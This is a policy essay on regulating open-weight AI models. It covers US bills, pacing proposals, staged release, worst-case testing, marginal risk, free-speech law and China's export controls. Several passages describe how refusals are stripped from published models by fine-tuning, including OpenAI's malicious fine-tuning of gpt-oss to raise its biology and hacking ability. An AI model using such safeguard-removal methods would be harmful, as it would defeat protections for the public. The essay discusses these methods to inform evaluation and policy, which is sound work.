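Premise 6 could become stronger for AI research if new methods needed fewer chips, or if a small group found an idea that worked at any scale and published it. For now, large foreign developers with their own data centres are the more serious exception. A government can know about such a developer but have no jurisdiction over it, and this problem would remain even if every developer kept its weights private.

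### What current proposals restrict

In July 2026, Americans were debating both open weights and the speed of AI research. Willison discussed the two debates together, noting that Pacing the Frontier, an open letter with 1,324 signatures from AI company employees, came out within days of Anthropic's statement on open weights. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. But policymakers rarely connected the two subjects. In September, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention.

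In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it, so it is hard to know how officials would treat a company that planned to publish its weights. The usual estimates of how far open models lag behind leading closed ones are all longer than 30 days, so an open model is unlikely to undercut a review of that length.

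Three more ambitious proposals are before Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

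The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by having government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable, or limit the inputs to their development, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

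The table sorts these plans, together with Amodei's three essays, by what they restrict.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Effect of an equally able open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| June essay | Release of models that fail safety tests | The blocked ability becomes available anyway |
| September essay | The pace of development, by agreement among companies and then governments | The agreement weakens if the open model's developer hasn't joined |
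| November essay | Training runs, and research use of a new model inside the company | Both limits still bind the company |
| US access framework | Release, for up to 30 days | Little, because the review is usually over by then |
| FRONTIER Act | Release of models that the government judges dangerous | The blocked ability becomes available anyway |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | The blocked ability becomes available anyway |
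| SAFE AI Act | Release, internal use and the growth of ability | Limits on release lose much of their force, but the others still bind the company |

Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills mentions no separate rule for published weights. A government could use a power to block releases on an open-weight model if it acted before publication and had jurisdiction over the developer. That power wouldn't stop Moonshot from publishing in China, so blocking an American model would keep its abilities from the public only until a developer like Moonshot caught up.

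Timing is an even bigger problem for the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If open models lag closed ones by two to ten months, they would catch up to the best closed models available at the bill's passage with 8 to 16 months left before those measures began. The act might still restrain later, stronger models, but it would probably do very little to restrain today's.

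The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would affect developers of open and closed models differently. Suppose a company runs Amazon's Ergo without any approval steps and the agent deletes another firm's records. Amazon didn't choose the harness and can't switch off the copy, but it might have to pay. Amodei wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that passage with approval. His approach would put more of the blame on the company that ran the agent. Strict liability might persuade Amazon to stop publishing weights, but it would matter much less to a foreign developer with nothing in the United States to lose.

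In a June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and says that regulators should be able to have a model's release "blocked or reversed". The comparison works for a closed model. An aviation authority can ground a faulty type of aircraft because it knows who flies it, and Anthropic showed in June that it could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. But no regulator could reverse the release of K3.1 Pro, because its weights are public.

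In the July statement, Amodei accepts that nobody can withdraw published weights. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He says the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means the Chinese government would have to agree.

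This position is slightly at odds with the November essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, reports that Amodei now prefers to slow development by blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safety and security. The developer of a closed model can satisfy such a rule with filters, monitoring and bans, but a developer that publishes weights has only safeguards that others can remove cheaply. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid publishing any model above the threshold. Weaker models could still be published, so this would not be the ban on all open weights that Amodei rejects, but it would affect developers of the strongest open models in much the same way.

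*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, but not those of internal and research models. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, thinks this would slow the race. It might, if companies earned less from models that anyone could host and so had less to spend on the next ones. But the weights of every model on sale would be public from the start, so no limit on using those models would bind everyone for even a day. Companies would also have a strong reason to keep their best models to themselves and use them for research.

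### What pacing training would leave open

Nobody can publish a model before it is trained, so slowing training avoids much of this problem. Amodei's November principles go partway toward that. The essay calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but Parekh says its principles would let the government stop a training run inside a company even without an imminent danger. Parekh considers this close to requiring a licence to train.

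Companies have also slowed some training voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed that it paused training its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei, quoted by Lotz, called the delay substantial in a race where leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is about a third of the four-month average lead over open models. The security work also matters for deployment limits because stolen weights can end up public.

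Slowing down training can't take back models that are already public, and it may not stop people from improving them. Moonshot used further training to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro, which is much better at hacking. K3's weights are public, so another developer with enough chips could try something similar. A cap on computing power would cover a project as large as Cursor's Composer 2, but only if the law counted further training as training. Smaller training jobs would stay below the cap, and it wouldn't cover improvements to a model's harness, which require no training.

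Amodei's preferred capability thresholds avoid that loophole in principle, because they depend on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. But applying them requires testing the model, and while a regulator can test a model at Anthropic before its release, it can't test a derivative that a private group has trained in secret.

A limit on training also works only where the government that sets it has power. Amodei recognised this in his September essay and made international coordination the last of his three steps. He also asked the US government not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

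China's commerce ministry said Amodei's essay confirmed that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The state-run newspaper Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, called the plan hostile and said it asks for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology firm.

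Xiang's complaint points to a real conflict between restricting chips and reaching a joint agreement. Restricting chips would slow Chinese training and lengthen the lag, so American limits would last longer. But it also gives China a reason to refuse a joint agreement, which would be the only way to bind Chinese developers directly. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

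That advantage might grow. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and large-scale distillation. A lead that long would let a one-year limit hold against Chinese developers for its full term, though Mistral or an American company could still publish a better model in the meantime. Anthropic would gain from both measures, and nobody has tested whether they would work that well.

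Some narrower cooperation seems possible. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China, and the July statement suggests that preventing AI-made biological weapons is also in China's interest. A hotline doesn't restrict anyone's training. An agreement to test whether each strong model can help someone make biological weapons would be more useful, because it could cover Moonshot's and Z.ai's models before the companies publish them.

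### Preparing society instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

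Their view is compatible with premises 1 to 5 but rejects premise 6. They argue that a few people with a powerful model can't cause most of the feared outcomes by themselves, and that the extent of those outcomes depends on what everyone else does. This seems right for jobs. An insurer needs time to change its software, retrain managers and satisfy its regulator, whichever model it buys.

The argument is less convincing for attacks. Slow institutions delay repairs as well as the useful effects of AI. Criminals took up ARTEX within months of its appearance, while many organisations take longer than that to install a security update. The three writers also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended work. Much of hacking is easy to check, because an exploit either works or fails. This gives some reason to expect open models to become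 dangerous in hacking before they can do open-ended work such as running a claims department.

Unlike limits on deployment, resilience keeps working after an open model catches up. British officials thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks they saw in autumn 2026, and a locked account resists an agent whether the agent runs on Claude or Kimi. Partial success also helps, since each hospital that repairs its systems protects its own patients even if other hospitals do nothing. Biological defence is harder, because an effective vaccine may take years.

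A limit on deployment can provide some of the time needed to build resilience. Suppose a hospital takes eight months to install a fix after its supplier learns of a flaw. If a limit gives the supplier and the hospital five months' warning, the hospital remains exposed for three months. Cutting the installation time to four months would close that gap, and the hospital would also install the next fix sooner.

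## The decision to publish as a point of control

The hospital gets its five months' warning only if nobody publishes an equally capable model sooner. Until a model's weights come out, a single organisation controls whether to publish them. Before 1 December 2026, Amazon could have kept Ergo behind its own filters permanently, and the US government could have tried to make Amazon delay publication. Since then, everyone who has downloaded the files has decided separately whether to keep the model behind filters, including people who would ignore any rule.

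Besides publishing or withholding the weights, a developer can wait, cut dangerous material from the training data as Moonshot did, or give the weights only to approved users. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compared eleven measures of this kind. The institute's researchers thought two of the most important were filtering the training data to lower the risk and auditing with full access to the weights to measure it.

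### Testing the model an attacker could make

An ordinary safety test sends the finished model dangerous requests and counts the refusals. That reveals little about a model whose weights will be public, since 51 examples were enough to remove Llama 3's refusals. The tester has to fine-tune the model and give it tools, as a hostile user would, and then measure what it can do.

To estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in two dangerous subjects, biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and let the model browse the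 web. For hacking, the model practised "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy requires special safeguards. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it didn't advance the state of the art much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

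The reasoning seems sound. If a model is too weak to need safeguards even after hostile training, removing them does the public little harm, and people did publish hundreds of uncensored versions of gpt-oss within months. But OpenAI designed and graded the test, and had an interest in passing. The worst case may also be worse now than on the day of the test, because anyone can apply the training methods and harnesses of late 2026 to weights from 2025.

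Tse and colleagues require this kind of testing in the framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026. They say that ordinary tests give only a lower limit on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated attacks give a tighter upper limit. Strictly speaking, a simulated attack also gives a lower limit, because a cleverer attacker might get further, but that limit is much more informative.

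Their framework weighs four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after someone modifies it to cause harm, and how well society could absorb that harm. The first two raise more concern for an open model because it becomes available to careful hospitals and criminal gangs at the same time. The framework therefore treats an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. OpenAI, by contrast, compared the altered gpt-oss with the same "High" level that it uses for its closed models.

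The combined judgement puts a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary precautions, but only if the risk would stay acceptable after malicious fine-tuning. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release. The developer should suspend the release of a red model. Under the framework, developers should also repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, the tools or the form of release.

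Notably, a company that publishes strong weights has put its name to this framework. But the framework is voluntary, and it gives no formula for combining the four factors, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. It also leaves out loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publication makes this worse. That exclusion is debatable, because nobody can switch off every copy of a published agent that has gone wrong, whereas a developer can switch off a closed one.

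### Publishing in stages

A developer that isn't sure about a model can widen access in stages and learn something at each stage that it couldn't have learned at the previous one.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Can the developer still go back? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by staff and auditors who have the weights | What the model can do after hostile fine-tuning | Yes |
| Service for vetted partners | Specialist misuse, and flaws that defenders should repair | Yes |
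| Service for the public | Rare faults, and ways round the safeguards | Yes |
| Weights for approved users | How modified versions behave in real work | Only if nobody leaks them |
| Weights for everyone | Whatever users choose to report | No |

A public stage is useful mainly because it produces many more conversations. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 conversations has an 18% chance of producing it at least once. With 100,000 conversations, the fault will almost certainly appear, on average about ten times, though somebody still has to notice it.

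Offering a model as a service first also lets outsiders test it without being given the weights. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 this way in July, before Moonshot published the weights. They couldn't fine-tune the model, so they tested only what it could do as Moonshot served it.

Z.ai went through several of these stages with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The whole process took two weeks. Epoch AI later got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox, so either the evaluations missed this ability or Z.ai knew about it and published anyway.

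A staged release can also mislead if the model changes between stages. Mistral kept training Large 4 after the preview, so the people who tried the preview tested a weaker version than the one Mistral published. Mistral may well have repeated its own tests, as the framework would require, but the preview can't count as evidence about the final version.

The fourth stage, giving weights only to verified users, is the most attractive compromise because a university can study a model that the public can't download. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on a model's assessed risk, and in a later article they suggest restricting some weights in this way. The weights can still leak, as Meta's first LLaMA did when somebody posted it on 4chan while it was at this stage. Verified researchers could instead fine-tune a model on the developer's machines, which keeps the files in one place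 but doesn't help a hospital that can't send patient records elsewhere.

### Small additions that accumulate

Whatever the tests find, a developer will also consider marginal risk, which is the extra harm from a release compared with what people could already do without it. If an attacker can download an equally good model today, withholding another one achieves very little. This is why OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models as well as measuring its ability.

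A review of an open model has to compare it with tools that attackers can actually get. A closed model may write better exploits, but its filters and bans make it less useful to a criminal. Treating the two as equally available would make the open release look safer than it is.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks a related question about closed models: does restricting one provider control an ability, or only who can get it easily? For Claude Mythos Preview, the answer seems to have changed over time. Restricting the model limited criminals' access to hacking ability of that level for about five months, and probably limited it much less after that.

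The choice of baseline can also change the answer. In Moonshot's exploit test, Kimi K3.1 Pro did slightly worse than DeepSeek's latest open model, so by that comparison it added nothing to what was already available. But it scored nearly 48 percentage points higher than its July predecessor. Both comparisons are correct, and a developer that wants to publish will prefer the first.

The difficulty grows over a series of releases, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. For example, a regulator might approve any model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by less than one percentage point over the best model already public. If eight models come out in a year and each adds 0.9 points, the regulator will approve all eight, and the chance will rise by 7.2 points without anyone having decided to accept that increase.

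Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A regulator could instead measure every release against a fixed date, with a total limit of, say, 3 points. The first three models would pass, but the fourth would fail because it would bring the total to 3.6. That would control the total, but the fourth developer could fairly complain that its model was no more dangerous than the others. Developers would also have a reason to publish early, before competitors used up the allowance.

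A fixed limit makes even less sense if a foreign developer ignores it. Once Moonshot has published a model, forbidding an American company to publish a weaker one prevents hardly any harm. Marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that from models already available, is therefore a reasonable test for one developer acting alone but a poor one for a group that could agree to wait. Society should be able to absorb more risk as its defences improve, so both kinds of limit need regular revision.

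### The letters of July 2026

These questions became a public dispute after the release of Kimi K3. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) credits Nvidia and Microsoft with leading the letter, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) says Microsoft guided it. Willison counts 235 signatories by 2 August. OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic didn't sign.

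The signatories argue that open models give startups and universities access to AI, create competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and many outside researchers can find flaws that one company would miss. They urge the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power and shared training data instead.

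Anthropic replied three days later. It agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. It disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It proposed mandatory tests to settle these questions, with exemptions for weaker models such as those from startups and academic groups.

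Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them. Their factual disagreement is narrower than the argument suggested. The letter doesn't mention mandatory tests, and Anthropic opposes a ban. The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks, because nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can find and fix a faulty line of code.

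Other critics object to any requirement for approval. A Washington Examiner opinion article argues that Americans shouldn't need federal permission to publish weights or face indefinite liability for what strangers build with them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open models would favour closed ones at home and leave other countries to lead in open models abroad.

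Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can let people upload any model they like and also prevent catastrophes. He complains that opponents describe bills as "killing open source" even when the bills restrict only the largest closed developers. As an example of how lawmakers treat open models, he cites the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require large providers to be able to shut off a model in a crisis. It exempts open models, which couldn't comply, but he expects their supporters to worry that a later government will remove the exemption.

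Whether a test amounts to a ban depends on what happens when a model fails it. A duty to run tests and publish the results would not forbid any release, though embarrassing results might lead a developer to wait. A rule that a model must stay below a certain level of dangerous ability after hostile fine-tuning would ban the strongest open models if they can't meet it, and allow the others. A licence that an official can refuse for any reason could block every release. The critics are right to fear such a licence, but that fear is a poor argument against requiring developers to test their models and publish the results.

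Testing a very large model by hostile fine-tuning takes expensive machines and skilled people. OpenAI could test gpt-oss with its own training tools, but a university group might have to give up its release. Anthropic's proposed exemption for weaker models would help, and a government could run the tests for developers that can't afford them.

The worry about concentrated power is more serious, because tests don't address it. The signatories describe a small number of closed providers as single points of failure. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Its writer works for Reflection, which signed the letter, but the June shutdown of Fable 5 showed what such dependence can mean. If regulators stopped every strong open model, a few companies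 and the officials who supervise them would become considerably more powerful. Someone could reasonably accept a higher risk of attacks to avoid that, especially if they don't trust the government.

### A ban on Chinese models

The letter was partly a response to reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) quotes the president of Replit, a programming company that signed the letter, criticising the idea. Mowshowitz thinks the White House saw American companies' reliance on Chinese models as a security risk, which it could reduce by restricting those models, supporting better American ones, or both.

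Such a ban would come too late to control publication, because the weights are already public. It would regulate use instead, and would mostly restrain companies that obey the law, such as Airbnb. It might protect them from hidden flaws in a foreign model, but it would do little about attackers, for the reasons Anthropic gave. As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the United States had chosen narrower measures, including support for American open models.

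Hedlin argues against a different ban, on open models in general. If American developers stopped publishing, he expects Chinese models to spread through the rest of the world, possibly with weaker safeguards. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. He also suggests that closed developers sell open developers the right to train on the closed models' answers.

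The payment would give a government some influence over publication without requiring a licence, since a developer that failed the safety standard wouldn't get the money. But the government might pay for stronger open models before anyone knows how to make their safeguards last. The outcome would depend on whether the standard required testing those safeguards under hostile fine-tuning.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

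A US rule on publication must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. If weights are speech, a rule requiring official approval before a developer publishes them would be a prior restraint.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models are "pure speech" because they model human expression. On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show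 a compelling reason and use the narrowest workable means.

Rozenshtein's argument seems better to the extent that nobody learns anything by reading trillions of numbers. But researchers do publish weights to share scientific results, and other researchers study them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still treats a restriction on open release as a possible prior restraint.

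Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whichever way the courts decide. One precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if the censor acted within a short, fixed time, went to court to justify a refusal, and got a prompt ruling. A similar rule for weights might give a regulator 60 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish it unless the regulator had persuaded a judge to block it. This would also partly address critics' fear that officials could refuse a licence for any reason.

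### China's decisions about publication

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the mandatory tests that Anthropic wants depend on China taking part. Hedlin thinks agreement would be easier if both countries published strong models, because their promises would then be comparable. A proposal from a country that publishes no strong models could look like an attempt to hold China back.

The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. Nine days after Reuters reported this, Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech that also called for monitoring and emergency systems. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open-weight models?* warns against reading the speech as support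 for open weights regardless of the danger.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to regulate open-weight models in three tiers. Developers would publish basic models freely, submit leading ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive for use inside China. The government has good reason to keep some models open, since they help offset China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to design for.

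On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not foreigners' use of a hosted service. In June the US government had done nearly the reverse, restricting foreigners' access to Fable 5 as a service while its export law did not restrict published weights. The Chinese approach makes more sense for a government worried about irreversible spread.

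The draft is much softer on open models than that suggests, since it simplifies licensing for open-source exports and exempts technology that is already public. It may still affect hacking ability. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security holes. A model like GLM-5.3 can find security holes very well.

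*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (Chilukuri, 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues more cautiously that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply but isn't doing so. Events so far fit the more cautious reading, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November even though some exporters had been required to register transfers since 16 October.

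Developers have also voluntarily become more careful. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro, and Mistral gave governments time to test Large 4. But all three then published their weights, which suggests that developers are delaying and editing releases more than they are closing their models.

If China kept its best models at home, open models would probably fall further behind closed ones. At release, Amazon's Ergo trailed closed models by nearly three times as long as K3.1 Pro had. Limits on closed models might then stay effective for closer to six months than two, at least until American or European developers caught up. The Chinese government and the companies it chose would still have the stronger models, which is the outcome that worries Anthropic most.
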